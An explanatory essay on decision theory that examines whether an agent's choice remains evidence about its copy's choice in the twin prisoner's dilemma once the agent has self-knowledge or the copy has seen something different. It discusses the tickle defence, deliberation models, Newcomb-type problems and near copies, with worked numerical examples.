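# Self-knowledge, differing observations and the evidence an agent has about its copy's choice

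## An agent, its copy and what one choice says about the other

The twin prisoner's dilemma is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent ought to choose given its beliefs and aims. In an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, two players each either "cooperate" or "defect". Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off if both defect than if both cooperate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed games with this structure at the Rand Corporation in 1950, and Albert Tucker supplied the title and the prison sentences. The twin version changes only the second player, who is a copy of the first, meaning an agent that makes decisions in the same way (an exact copy) or in very nearly the same way (a near copy). The two play once, in separate rooms, and neither can affect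 the other's choice.

Finnveden's *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?* uses a version with small sums, which are easier to calculate with. Players have buttons that cost $1 to press and send $3 to somebody else. If two players have one button each, they are in a donation game, where pressing counts as cooperating and not pressing counts as defecting. If both press, each gains $2. If neither presses, neither gains or loses anything. If only one presses, that player loses $1 and the other gains $3. Each player cares only about its own money.

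An agent that pays learns something about how a mind like its own responds to this game. Its copy has such a mind, so by paying, the agent gets evidence that it will receive $3, even though its payment cannot make the copy pay.

An agent's choice can be evidence about its copy's choice, but two kinds of knowledge might weaken or remove that evidence. The first is self-knowledge. An agent that knows what it wants and can follow its own reasoning may already know what it will choose, and it is then hard to see what it could still learn from the act itself. The second is knowledge that the copy has seen something different, such as another message, or a red hat where the agent has a blue one.

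Both questions matter most under evidential decision theory (EDT), the rule to choose the act with the highest expected utility conditional on performing it. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* writes the expected utility of an act A as

```
EU(A) = U(O1) · Cr(S1 | A) + ... + U(On) · Cr(Sn | A)
```

Here S1 to Sn are the possible states of the world (in the donation game there are two, "the copy pays" and "the copy does not"), O1 to On are the outcomes A leads to in those states, U is utility, and Cr is credence, the agent's degree of belief. The vertical bar means "given that". Causal decision theory (CDT) says to choose the act whose causal consequences have the highest expected utility. It uses the same sum but replaces Cr(S | A) with the credence that S would hold if the agent were to do A. The textbook illustrates the difference with Nazi Germany's attempt to build nuclear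 weapons. Someone who learns that Germany did have them in 1944 should infer that something, perhaps sabotage, prevented their use, since nobody used them. But someone who asks what would have happened if Germany had had them will probably conclude that Hitler would have dropped them. In the twin game, the copy's choice does not causally depend on the agent's, so CDT assigns the same probability to the copy paying whichever act the agent considers.

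Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, write the two rules in a way that keeps the agent's observations in view. With V for the utility of the outcome and x for everything observed so far, the agent picks the act a that maximises

```
EDT:   E( V | Obs = x, Act = a )
CDT:   E( V | do(Act = a), Obs = x )
```

The "do" marks an intervention, which sets the act to a, updates whatever is causally downstream of it, and leaves everything else unchanged. Under their own functional decision theory (FDT), an agent should choose as if it were setting the output of its decision function everywhere that function is computed. The x in the EDT line stands for everything the agent has observed, including anything it has observed about itself. An EDT agent conditions on x as well as on its act, so new self-knowledge can change the evidential value of an act without changing any payoffs.

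In the simplest case, the agent is a deterministic computer program that wants money only for itself. A perfect copy of it runs far away, and both receive identical inputs, down to the furniture of a simulated room. Each can either send the other $1,000,000 or take $1,000 for itself. Unless one malfunctions, they must make the same choice, because a deterministic program always gives the same output for the same input. So either both end up with $1,000,000 or both end up with $1,000.

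Suppose the program is initially 1% confident that its copy will send the money. CDT uses that 1% for both acts, so the expected value is $10,000 for sending and $11,000 for taking, and the program takes. But if it sends, it should expect $1,000,000. Leslie (1991) made a similar point about a double in the other half of the universe: anyone who wants a bird killed there need only throw a stone here. Leslie called this "quasi-causing" and granted that it is not true causation.

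Defenders of CDT can accept this whole description and still defect. Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, held that defecting is rational however certain the partners are that they will decide alike, since each is better off defecting than it would have been otherwise. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor has put $1,000,000 in an opaque box if and only if it predicted that the player would leave behind a second, transparent box holding $1,000. Lewis argued that the other prisoner plays the predictor's part. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Hurley and Bermúdez as dissenting from the equivalence. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* supports CDT with the example of a friend who has seen inside the opaque box. The friend would advise taking both boxes whatever was inside, so the player may as well follow that advice without hearing it. A friend who had watched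 the copy choose would likewise advise keeping the dollar.

Lewis and his opponents can agree on whether the evidence exists and how strong it is, because their dispute is about what to do with it.

### How much evidence cooperation needs

Finnveden measures the evidence by a difference between two probabilities, and writes it d. Call it the evidential dependence of the copy's choice on the agent's:

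```
d = P(copy cooperates | agent cooperates, K)
  - P(copy cooperates | agent defects, K)
```

K stands for everything the agent knows. For the deterministic twin, d is 1, because the copy is certain to cooperate if the agent cooperates and certain not to if the agent defects. If the agent's choice gives no evidence about the copy's, d is 0. The definition requires both acts to have nonzero probability. An agent already certain that it will cooperate can't condition on defecting, so d is undefined for that agent.

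In the donation game, paying costs the agent $1 and comes with a probability p of receiving $3. Not paying costs nothing and comes with a probability q of receiving $3.

```
EU(pay)      = 3p - 1
EU(not pay)  = 3q
difference   = 3(p - q) - 1 = 3d - 1
```

Under EDT, the agent pays if d exceeds 1/3. Under CDT, a single probability replaces both p and q, so the terms multiplied by three cancel and paying is worse by one dollar at every value of d. So neither self-knowledge nor a difference in what the copy saw can change a CDT agent's choice.

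Other payoffs change the threshold considerably. In the dilemma that Yudkowsky and Soares use, mutual cooperation brings each player $1,000,000 and mutual defection $1,000, while a lone defector gets $1,001,000 and a lone cooperator nothing. Cooperating is then worth 1,000,000p and defecting 1,000 + 1,000,000q, so EDT favours cooperation when d exceeds 0.001. Lewis, using the same payoffs, averaged the agent's confidence that the two will match if it cooperates and its confidence that they will match if it defects. He found that EDT and CDT recommend different choices once this average exceeds 0.5005. The average equals (1 + d)/2, so his condition is also that d exceeds 0.001. As he remarked, this is not a demanding standard, and a very poor replica could meet it.

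The general rule for such games is that d must exceed what a player loses by cooperating divided by what it gains from the other player's cooperation. This rule holds only when the loss and the gain simply add together. In the textbook's prison version, confessing saves three years if the partner confesses and one year if she stays silent, so the levels of p and q matter as well as their difference, d. If the partner is 80% likely to make the same choice, d is 0.6, and the expected sentence is 2.4 years for silence and 4 years for confession.

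Whether a fact that lowers d reverses an EDT agent's choice therefore depends on the stakes. If some piece of self-knowledge lowers d from 0.9 to 0.2, the agent stops paying in the donation game but still cooperates for the million. So even if self-knowledge weakens the evidence, it does not follow that an EDT agent should defect against its copy.

### Screening off

A fact screens off one event from another if, once an agent knows the fact, learning of the first event no longer changes the probability of the second. The usual setting is a common cause. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* takes an old suggestion of the tobacco companies, that a gene produces both a desire to smoke and cancer, while smoking itself is harmless:

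```
            gene
           /    \
          v      v
     desire      cancer
        |
        v
     smoking
```

To someone who knows nothing else about a person, the person's smoking is evidence of cancer, because it suggests the desire to smoke, which suggests the gene, which makes cancer more likely. But a person who already feels the desire has that evidence before deciding. Smoking adds nothing to it, so the probability of cancer is the same whether the person smokes or not. The tickle defence of EDT builds on this observation, with the desire as the noticeable "tickle".

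*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas*, a 2026 research note, describes a game between two instances of one language model. An instance that cooperates loses one point and gives the other two. Evidential decision theory (EDT) therefore favors cooperating only if d, the difference between the probability that the other instance cooperates given that this one cooperates and given that it defects, exceeds 1/2. The instances have the same weights and prompt, so they have effectively the same probability of cooperating, though each chooses separately. EDT's argument for cooperating relies on this shared probability, because an instance that cooperates has some evidence that instances like it usually do.

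An agent's choice can stop being evidence about its copy's choice once the agent knows its own probability of cooperating. Suppose the probability they share is either 90% or 10%, and the agent finds the two equally likely. If it cooperates, it becomes 90% confident that the true figure is 90%, and the chance that its copy cooperates is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If it defects, the chance is 0.18. So d is 0.64, which is more than enough to favour cooperating in the donation game. But if the agent already knows that the true figure is 90%, it expects its copy to cooperate with probability 0.9 whatever it does itself, so d is zero.

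The chance that the two players make the same choice is still 82%, as it was while the agent was ignorant. This resemblance is easy to confuse with dependence, but they are different quantities. Even if the copy will very probably do what the agent does, the agent's choice may not be strong evidence about the copy's.

Incomplete self-knowledge only partly screens off the evidence that an agent's choice gives about its copy's. An agent that is 95% sure of the high figure has a d of about 0.25. In the donation game it should keep its dollar, since paying loses about 24 cents on average. With the million-dollar payoffs it should still cooperate, which gains it about $250,000 on average. It would have to be roughly 99.99% sure of its own disposition for defecting to be the better choice under EDT with those payoffs.

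Once the agent in the example knew the common probability, the only thing left open was a separate random draw for each player, so it could learn nothing about the other player's draw from its own. This is not true of every pair of copies. The deterministic twins' choices involve no randomness, so if one twin knows its motives and inputs but has not yet worked out what it will do, it would also learn what its copy will do by working that out.

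### Two parallel chains

It helps, then, to be specific about *what* the agent knows of itself. A decision has stages, and in a pair of copies each stage has a counterpart:

```
                       observations
                            |
                            v
AGENT     motives  -->  reasoning  -->  conclusion  -->  act
             ^              ^
             |              |
          [ copying: one design for both players ]
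             |              |
             v              v
COPY      motives  -->  reasoning  -->  conclusion  -->  act
                            ^
                            |
                       observations
```

Motives are the agent's desires and inclinations. Reasoning is the process of working from those motives and the agent's observations towards a conclusion, and the act is what the agent then does. Copying gives both players the same motives and method of reasoning, but what they observe can still differ because observations come from outside the player.

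The agent can reason back from its act, through its conclusion and reasoning, to whatever the two players have in common, and then forward along the other row to the copy's act. No arrow runs directly from one act to the other. Yudkowsky and Soares model an EDT agent in Newcomb's problem similarly, but they put a single item, which they call a "predisposition", between the act and the prediction. An agent that takes one box learns that it is probably a one-boxer and that the predictor probably saw this. Splitting the predisposition into stages lets us ask which part of it the agent knows.

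An agent can have self-knowledge at any point on the upper row. If it knows only its motives, it has learned the first link. Whether this blocks the evidence about its copy's choice depends on whether the reasoning that follows could still surprise the agent and would surprise its copy in the same way. An agent that can inspect its reasoning step by step, but has not reached the end, is further along the row. An agent that knows its conclusion has almost nothing left to learn from acting, except whether it will carry the conclusion out.

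A difference in observations affects the diagram in another way. It gives the agent no new information about its own row, but it changes the input to the copy's reasoning, so the same method may produce two answers. How far d falls depends on how much that input influences the method's answer. The colour of a hat may not affect anyone's decision about a dollar, but a light that shows one player that the other has already chosen could well do so.

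## The tickle defence: when knowing one's motives removes a correlation

The standard case against EDT is the smoking lesion, which is the tobacco companies' story with a brain lesion in place of the gene and a person who would enjoy smoking. *Rational Decision Theory* (1983), a dissertation on the foundations of CDT, lists the genetic version among the well-known counterexamples to theories like EDT, along with Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma.

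Smokers have the lesion more often than other people do, so someone who applies EDT without further thought will abstain from smoking, even though abstaining can't remove a lesion. *Egan and Agents* quotes Lewis's accusation that EDT endorses "the ostrich's useless policy of managing the news". The same essay borrows a case from the philosopher Huw Price, in which the early stage of a migraine makes people eat chocolate. Learning this is no reason to give up chocolate. Intuitions about these medical cases are firmer than intuitions about Newcomb's problem, so a defender of EDT will find it harder to accept the theory's apparent advice.

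The tickle defence grants that the person should smoke. It claims that EDT gives the same advice once the person takes account of what they know about themselves. The philosopher Ellery Eells gave the argument its best-known form in the early 1980s, and Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, reconstructs it. Applied to the lesion, it needs four premises:

1. The lesion affects whether a rational person smokes only by affecting what they believe and want.
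2. The person believes premise 1.
3. The person knows what they believe and want.
4. Smoking and cancer are correlated only because of the lesion.

Premise 1 excludes a lesion that moves the hand directly and one that changes how the person weighs their options. Khan (2023) reports in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* that Eells made the second exclusion because the person expects the training and genetic make-up behind their rationality to overwhelm any such effect.

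Now let T be a full description of the person's beliefs and desires. The argument takes three steps:

```
P(smoke  | T, lesion)  =  P(smoke  | T, no lesion)     premise 1
P(lesion | T, smoke)   =  P(lesion | T, not smoke)     independence is symmetric
P(cancer | T, smoke)   =  P(cancer | T, not smoke)     premise 4
```

By premise 3 the person already knows T, and by premise 2 their own credences follow this pattern. Smoking therefore gives them no evidence about cancer. The two acts then differ only in the pleasure of smoking, so EDT recommends smoking.

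Some invented figures show how much work the self-knowledge does. Suppose half of all people have the desire to smoke. Of those who have it, 90% smoke and 80% have the lesion. Of those who lack it, 10% smoke and 10% have the lesion. Then 90% of smokers have the desire, as do 10% of non-smokers, and

```
P(lesion | smoke)      =  0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1  =  0.73
P(lesion | not smoke)  =  0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1  =  0.17
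```

For someone who knows nothing about their motives, smoking raises the probability of the lesion from 0.17 to 0.73. For someone who knows they have the desire to smoke, the probability is 0.8 whether they smoke or not.

The figures of 0.8 depend on premise 1, which in statistical terms means that, among people with the desire, those who have the lesion smoke exactly as often as those who don't.

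### Imperfect introspection and causes that bypass motives

Lewis replied in a passage of *Causal decision theory* (1981) that Huttegger quotes. He accepted that a Newcomb problem cannot arise for a fully rational agent, if full rationality includes self-knowledge. But he thought that decision theory should also advise people who are only partly rational. Such people may be unable to tell exactly how strong their beliefs and desires are before they act, or something else may influence their choice.

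To see how each of these failures affects the argument, suppose that having the lesion lowers the person's utility by 100 units and smoking raises it by 10. Under EDT, the person abstains if smoking would raise the probability of the lesion by more than 0.1.

The defence can still work when introspection is imperfect, provided the person is nearly certain of their motives. A person who is 95% sure of having the desire should put the probability of the lesion at about 0.80 if they smoke and 0.58 if they don't, because abstaining would make them doubt that they have the desire. The difference is 0.22, so they abstain. If they are 99% sure, the difference falls to about 0.06 and they smoke.

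The tickle defence can fail when a cause affects choices without acting through motives. Suppose that among people with the desire to smoke, 95% of those with the lesion smoke but only 70% of those without it, and that 90% smoke overall. Someone who is certain of having the desire should then put the probability of the lesion at 0.84 if they smoke and 0.40 if they don't, so they abstain. Further introspection won't remove the correlation, because they already know their desires fully.

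EDT's recommendation depends on whether the person *believes* that the lesion bypasses their motives, which is why Eells needed premise 2. Someone who wrongly suspects that the lesion influences their choice directly will abstain, even if their choice in fact results only from their desires.

Huttegger answers Lewis by saying that every normative theory idealises. A CDT agent has to identify and weigh all the relevant causal relationships, which a less than ideal agent may also be unable to do. If the aim is to compare the two theories at their best, an agent that can't carry out EDT properly is no evidence against EDT. He also cites Robert Stalnaker's remark that it is unclear how anyone could act on beliefs to which they had no introspective access. This seems right, but a person may have enough access to act on a desire and still not know its strength well enough to be 99% sure of anything.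 Eells himself partly shared Lewis's worry. Sobel (1986), in *Metatickles and Ratificationism*, quotes him as saying that "it is desirable for a decision theory to be applicable to less sophisticated agents".

An agent can also get the same advice without introspection. *Egan and Agents* proposes that when an agent knows EDT would mislead it about a feature its act can't influence, it should use "fictive" conditional credences and set them equal by stipulation. This handles the smoker who can't read their own desires. But it requires the agent to know in advance what its act can and can't influence. It also changes EDT, whereas the tickle defence was attractive because it left EDT unchanged and required only more evidence.

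### Deliberation as a source of self-knowledge

The name comes from an imaginary case in which a person feels a tickle in the left little finger if and only if the predictor has put the million in the box. Someone who notices the tickle, or its absence, learns nothing more about the box's contents from their choice. Real predictors don't produce such a tickle, but Eells argued that a sophisticated agent always has a substitute, the "metatickle", which is a proposition about its own beliefs and desires.

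In one version of the argument, which Sobel describes, the agent acquires this knowledge by deliberating. It calculates expected utilities and leans towards an act, then recalculates given that leaning, adjusts it, and repeats this until nothing changes. Eells held that by then the agent's acts no longer give it evidence about anything it believes they can't cause. Richard Jeffrey, who had developed the version of EDT under attack, argued similarly that an agent chooses using the credences it has at the end of deliberation. His argument didn't depend on a common cause, and his related requirement of ratifiability made the idea a rule of choice.

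Huttegger complains that neither of them explained in enough detail how deliberation gets the agent to that point. Brian Skyrms tried to supply this detail in the early 1980s with a mathematical model of deliberation, but the result counted against their view.

In Skyrms's model, an agent facing Newcomb's problem starts with some probability of taking both boxes and revises it while thinking. The probability rises while taking both boxes has the higher expected utility, falls while taking one box does, and stays the same if the two are equal. The expected utilities depend on the probability that the million is there given that the agent takes one box, and the probability that it is there given that the agent takes both.

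Suppose deliberation doesn't change the probability that the $1,000,000 is there given each choice, say 0.9 if the agent takes one box and 0.1 if it takes both. Then taking one box has an expected value of $900,000 and taking both has an expected value of $101,000, and the agent almost always ends up taking one. But in that case the agent has learned nothing about its own attitudes, and the tickle defence depends on that knowledge. So Skyrms let the two probabilities converge as the agent becomes certain of what it will do, whichever act that is.

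With these payoffs, EDT favours one box as long as the gap is above 0.001. An undecided agent has a wide gap, so it moves towards one box. As it becomes surer of taking one box, the gap narrows until it reaches 0.001 and the two acts tie. If the agent became any surer, taking both boxes would look better and it would move back, so it stays at the tie, "never free of those nagging Eellsian doubts", in Skyrms's words. If, for example, the gap is 0.8 when the agent is evenly undecided and shrinks in proportion to the product of the two acts' probabilities, the agent gets stuck when it is about 99.97% sure of taking one box. With these invented numbers, only an agent that starts out more than 99.97% sure of taking both boxes ends up certain of doing so.

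In *Metatickles and the dynamics of deliberation*, Eells (1984) responded with a different model. According to Huttegger, it gives the agent an attitude to how urgently it must act, so that an agent in a hurry avoids lingering in indecision. Huttegger objects that a tendency to rush or procrastinate is not among the preferences that EDT uses, so Eells had in effect built a new decision theory. Huttegger also doubts that urgency alone would lead the agent towards taking two boxes rather than one.

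### Huttegger's model

Huttegger keeps Skyrms's rule for how the probability of an act changes, but drops the assumption that the gap between the two conditional probabilities closes only as the agent becomes certain of its act. In his model, they move towards each other throughout deliberation, however certain the agent is, and stay equal once they meet.

An agent that starts at 0.9 and 0.1 might pass through these stages:

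| P(million, given one box) | P(million, given both) | Value of one box | Value of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | $900,000 | $101,000 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | $600,000 | $401,000 |
| 0.5004 | 0.4996 | $500,400 | $500,600 |

For most of its deliberation the agent becomes more inclined to take one box. It reverses only near the end, when the gap drops below 0.001, and then moves to certainty that it will take both. The acts tie somewhere between the last two rows. Skyrms's agent would have stopped there, but Huttegger's continues to examine itself. Huttegger sees no reason for a rational agent to stop at a tie while its acts are still correlated with the contents of the box, since more thought might turn up something relevant. The tie is also fragile, because any further narrowing of the gap favours taking both boxes.

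This agent ends up thinking the million is 50% likely whichever act it considers, but only because the probabilities of the million given each act are made to add up to one. Huttegger also works through the case where the two can vary separately. The agent again ends up certain of taking both boxes, though how likely it thinks the million is depends on further assumptions.

The model assumes that self-examination closes the gap, which Eells had to argue for. Huttegger adds that if the gap closes, an EDT agent ends up taking both boxes from practically any starting point, regardless of the details of how it closes. Skyrms's result had left that in doubt.

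Huttegger accepts that the gap may remain, because deliberation can cycle without producing information, and an agent may believe that the predictor knows more about how it chooses than it does. He says that an agent acts with "integrity" if its choice depends purely on its credences, its utilities and a decision rule that it regards as correct. If an agent has a full view of its beliefs and desires but still finds its act informative about the box, it must think that something else is influencing its choice, and so must conclude that it lacks integrity. This is the same situation as the lesion that bypasses motives. Huttegger considers it uncomfortable for any agent, including a CDT agent, who "may choose correctly for the wrong reasons".

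In Newcomb's problem, a hidden influence that kept the gap at one percentage point would make an EDT agent take one box. In the donation game, the gap would have to stay above a third for the agent to pay.

### Problems with no dominant act

In Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion, one act is dominant, meaning it is better than the other whatever the state of the world. Once the agent's act gives no evidence about the state, EDT must recommend the dominant act, however likely the agent thinks each state is. Sobel pointed out that this is a special feature of those problems. He granted for the sake of argument that deliberation removes every misleading correlation, and described a case in which EDT and CDT would still disagree.

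A person at the cinema wants popcorn but is nearly sure that the vendor has sold out. They also believe that the cinema flashes a subliminal message if and only if there is popcorn. They think they are so suggestible that they will almost certainly go for popcorn if the message influences them and stay seated if it doesn't. Going would be very good if there is popcorn and very bad if there is none. The person is nearly sure that there is none, so according to CDT, they should stay seated. But their going would be a nearly certain sign of popcorn, so according to EDT, they should go.

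Suppose the EDT agent deliberates as Eells describes. Going looks better, so the agent becomes more confident that it will go, and therefore more confident that there is popcorn. By the end, it is nearly sure that there is popcorn whether it goes or not, so the correlation has disappeared, as Eells said it would, and going still looks better. A CDT agent with the same initial beliefs leans towards staying, takes that as further evidence that there is no popcorn, and stays. The correlation disappears for both agents, but they end up with opposite beliefs about the vendor.

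Eells denied that this was a counterexample. Sobel (1991), in *Non-dominance, third person and non-action newcomb problems, and metatickles*, still maintained that even ideal agents following the two theories would act differently in some problems without a dominant act.

Khan finds a similar limit in Huttegger's model, using a problem called Death in Damascus. Death has an appointment with Tereza tomorrow, in either Damascus or Aleppo, and has reliably predicted where she will be. She is in Damascus and can stay or flee to Aleppo. Surviving is worth 10 and fleeing costs 1:

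| | Death in Damascus | Death in Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | 0 | 10 |
| Flee | 9 | -1 |

Under simple EDT, Tereza stays, since she expects to meet Death either way and staying saves the cost of the journey. Under CDT she can't settle, because as soon as she leans towards one city, she has reason to think Death will be there. On some more elaborate versions of CDT, she should leave the choice to a chance device that sends her to Aleppo with a probability slightly below one half. Khan asks whether Huttegger's evidential deliberation can reach that last answer.

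Self-examination generally can't change which act looks better. Let s be the probability that Death is in Aleppo if Tereza stays, and f the probability that Death is in Aleppo if she flees. Staying is worth 10s and fleeing is worth 9 - 10f, so staying is better if s + f is above 0.9, and fleeing is better if it is below 0.9. Self-examination brings s and f together. If they approach each other at the same rate, which Khan considers the most plausible version, their sum doesn't change, so the ranking of the two acts doesn't either.

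Suppose Tereza begins with s at 0.01 and f at 0.99. Both end up at 0.5, and she stays. If she is slightly less confident that Death can foresee a flight, and begins with f at 0.85 instead, both end up at 0.43 and she flees. Where she finishes depends on where she started. If s and f can move at different rates, she might arrive at the chance device's odds, but only if the ratio between those rates is exactly right.

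In Newcomb's problem, EDT's verdict depends on the *difference* between the two conditional probabilities, and self-knowledge shrinks that difference. Khan therefore confirms Huttegger's result there, and shows that both findings hold for any two-act, two-state problem with the same payoff structure. Her conclusion that the metatickle approach has so far failed concerns the goal of making EDT and CDT agree everywhere, and Huttegger had claimed less than that. The donation game is like Newcomb's problem in this respect, because EDT's verdict there depends only on d. Someone who wants to resist the tickle defence in a game between copies therefore can't rely on Popcorn and Damascus, and would have to show that knowing one's motives leaves d large.

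### Leaving a system alone

In causal terms, the tickle defence applies a familiar statistical technique. Statisticians call a common cause like the gene a confounder, and they remove its effect by holding it fixed. In *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, Vassend (2022) describes Eells as doing this, with the tickle held fixed in place of the gene. He concludes that EDT with the confounders held fixed cannot always replace CDT.

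In his example, which involves no predictor or lesion, someone owns a computer that usually works but occasionally freezes. They know nothing about computers, and there is no repair shop nearby. It seems clear that they should leave it alone, because doing so won't change the probability that it works, and tinkering will lower it.

Vassend argues that the two reasons can't both be true under EDT. The conflict is easy to see if the owner assigns probabilities to their own acts. The overall probability that the computer works is then an average of its probability given each act, weighted by how likely each act is. If the probability given leaving it alone equals that average, the probabilities given the other acts can't all be lower.

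Vassend also describes a system that works if two of its parts, X and U, match. X normally follows U. Suppose that U is equally likely to be in either of its two states, and that the system works 90% of the time when left alone. If someone forces X into a fixed state without knowing the state of U, the system works 50% of the time. An owner who is equally likely to leave the system alone, force X into one state or force X into the other should put the overall probability that it works at about 63%. On that reckoning, going to the cinema instead of touching the system raises the probability that it works from 63% to 90%. Holding further facts fixed doesn't help, because the same averaging applies whatever those facts are. CDT avoids the problem by comparing each act with how the system behaves when nobody interferes.

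An EDT agent that has these numbers will still leave the machine alone, since 90% is better than 50%. Vassend's complaint concerns people who have only the two reasons and not the numbers. He thinks a theory of rational action should be able to represent why their inference is good. His complaint counts against treating EDT plus self-knowledge as equivalent to CDT. But it gives no reason to doubt that, under either theory, a smoker should smoke if they know their own desires and believe the lesion influences smoking only through them.

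## Knowing one's own reasoning while its conclusion is open

A smoker who already knows their own desires learns nothing more about whether they have the lesion by choosing to smoke. Suppose the deterministic twins in the donation game know their own desires too, and have also read their own source code. If knowing their motives had the same effect as it does for the smoker, a twin's decision to pay would no longer be evidence that its copy pays.

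The agent knows that both players want money, but that isn't enough for it to know whether the reasoning they share will end in paying or in keeping the dollar. Until it has worked that out, d stays at 1.

The lesion affects only a person's desires, whereas copies also share the reasoning that leads from desires to a choice. An agent can know its desires, and even every rule its reasoning follows, without knowing what it will conclude.

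Douglas Hofstadter, who named cooperation on these grounds "superrationality", wrote that schoolchildren don't choose what 507 divided by 13 is; they figure it out (quoted in Oesterheld, 2017, *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*). Two pupils doing that division in separate rooms both know the numbers and the method, much as the program knows its inputs and its code. Neither knows the answer yet, but the first to get 39 will also learn what the other will write down.

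*Smoking Lesion Steelman* describes agents with a different gap in their self-knowledge, which is that they can't read their own source code. One module holds their model of the world but has no access to their utility function. A second module combines that model with the utility function to value each act. An agent can therefore learn what it wants from its own acts, so the lesion correlation survives. Giving the agent access to its utility function would remove the correlation. The twins already have that access, and d is still 1.

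### Genes and algorithms

To defend superrational cooperation, Oesterheld had to address the medical cases, because critics say that anyone who follows correlations will also follow the misleading ones. He uses Yudkowsky's example of a gene that makes people chew gum and also gives them throat abscesses. Chewing protects against the abscesses, lowering the death rate from 99% to 89% among people with the gene and from 11% to 8% among people without it.

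Oesterheld's first reply is that the two correlations differ in kind. The gene causes the decision to chew, but he says the connection between similar algorithms is logical. If one cooperates, every other implementation of the same algorithm must too. Some theories can use this distinction, and he lists Wolfgang Spohn's variant of CDT and Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory, which both recommend chewing the gum and cooperating with copies. The distinction helps EDT less, because EDT uses only conditional probabilities, whatever their source. And literal copies do have a common cause, the copying.

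His second reply suits EDT better. The people in the gum study presumably didn't know that chewing was protective, so the gene probably worked by making them want gum. Someone who has read the study and calculates what to do decides in a different way. If the calculation makes them abstain, their abstaining isn't evidence of what the gene would have made them do. Oesterheld compares this to seeing wet grass when you know a sprinkler has watered it. The sprinkler already explains why the grass is wet, so the wet grass is no evidence of rain.

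Copies are different because the calculation that explains an agent's choice also explains its copy's. In the same comparison, their choices are like two lawns watered by one sprinkler system on a single timer. Wet grass on the first lawn is excellent evidence of wet grass on the second, and knowing that the sprinkler is responsible strengthens the inference.

Oesterheld's more general principle is that an agent that acts only for a certain reason gets no evidence about agents who don't know or care about that reason. He describes a game for 20 people in which cooperating gives every other player $2 and defecting gives the defector $5. Under EDT, an agent should cooperate if d averages more than 5/38, or about 0.13, over the other 19. Even a loose resemblance could be enough. But if the other 19 are known to make fun of superrationality, an agent that cooperates for superrational reasons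 learns nothing about them from its choice, so it should take the $5.

The principle also limits what an agent can achieve by choosing its reasons cleverly. A player called Dennis might like the rule "cooperate, unless your name is Dennis" because it favours him. But a player called Dana has the same kind of reason to exempt herself, so if Dennis adopts his rule, he should expect Dana to adopt hers and defect.

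### Uncertainty about one's own output

Probability theory usually assumes a reasoner that is certain of every logical consequence of what it knows. Given a program and its input, such a reasoner would know the output immediately. Real reasoners need time to compute, and until they finish they can be unsure of something that their knowledge already settles, which is called logical uncertainty. For example, most people would give each possible value of the hundredth digit of π a probability of about one in ten, although the definition of π determines the digit.

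An act can be evidence about a fact of this sort. Oesterheld imagines a predictor who foresees whether someone will raise their arm and tells them that the digit of π is 7 if they raise it and 1 if they don't. If the predictor is reliable, raising the arm is evidence that the digit is 7, even though raising it doesn't affect the digit. A person who already knows the digit can't learn anything about it this way.

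Twins are in the same position with respect to their own program. An agent may be 95% sure that its reasoning will lead it to pay, but it should still be certain that if it doesn't pay, the copy won't either. So d remains 1. The players who shared only an inclination to pay lost most of their evidence at that level of confidence, because most of the remaining uncertainty was about each player's own random draw. With deterministic twins, all the remaining uncertainty is about a result they share.

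Defenders of the tickle defence can still appeal to the end of deliberation. Jeffrey, whom Huttegger quotes, applied this idea to the prisoner's dilemma. A prisoner who knows which option they prefer at the end of deliberation already knows nearly as much about the other's choice as they will after acting. In Huttegger's model, the evidence fades earlier, as the agent learns about its inclinations. If a player in the donation game began with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, it would lean towards paying until the gap between them fell below a third, and then towards keeping its dollar.

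Jeffrey's point seems right, but it concerns an agent that has finished deliberating. The claim that the link between the agent's choice and its copy's fades gradually is harder to defend for exact copies, because whatever the agent discovers about itself along the way, it also discovers about the copy. If it notices that it leans towards paying, it learns that the copy leans that way too, but not whether both will follow that leaning or both will abandon it. That uncertainty links them until the agent reaches its answer.

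While a twin is still deliberating, its act can be evidence about its copy's choice even if its own choice follows entirely from its credences, its utilities and a rule it endorses. The copy's choice follows from the same things, and the twin hasn't yet worked out what they lead to. The twin therefore needn't suspect a hidden influence, which is how Huttegger explains cases where a self-aware agent's act remains informative.

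### Whose correlation it is

If the evidence depends on a computation being unfinished, its strength depends on what the agent believes before it finishes computing, as well as on the two algorithms. Oesterheld accepts something close to this when he says that correlations between decisions make sense only if probabilities are degrees of belief. Suppose two identical programs play a thousand times and both pay every time. A table of the results would show no correlation, because neither player's choice ever varies. Yet before the first game, either player's choice would have been very good evidence about the other's.

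For near copies, this leaves room for disagreement. Suppose Alice and Bob are programs of similar complexity that can read each other's code but can't run it to the end. Alice notices that they have the same overall structure, or that the same training process produced both, and becomes more confident that their outputs will match. She is relying on rules of thumb that have worked for other programs, and another good reasoner might have learned different ones.

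Suppose two observers agree that Bob is 90% likely to pay if Alice pays, but one thinks he is 20% likely to pay if she doesn't and the other thinks 80%. For the first observer d is 0.7, so under EDT Alice should pay, while for the second it is 0.1, so she should keep her dollar. If she pays, nothing Bob does can show which observer was right, because they disagreed only about what he would do if she didn't. Alice's program is deterministic, so her not paying was mathematically impossible all along. The observers could agree about every calculation that either of them ever checks and still disagree about d.

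This argument doesn't affect exact copies with identical inputs, since anyone who knows the set-up should put d at 1 even while unsure of the output. For near copies, experience puts some limits on d, because a reasoner that has watched many pairs of similar programs, some paying and some not, can learn how often they match. Experience limits d least when the two programs are unlike any pair the reasoner has seen, or when agents like Alice have hardly ever paid, so that nobody has seen what their counterparts do in that case.

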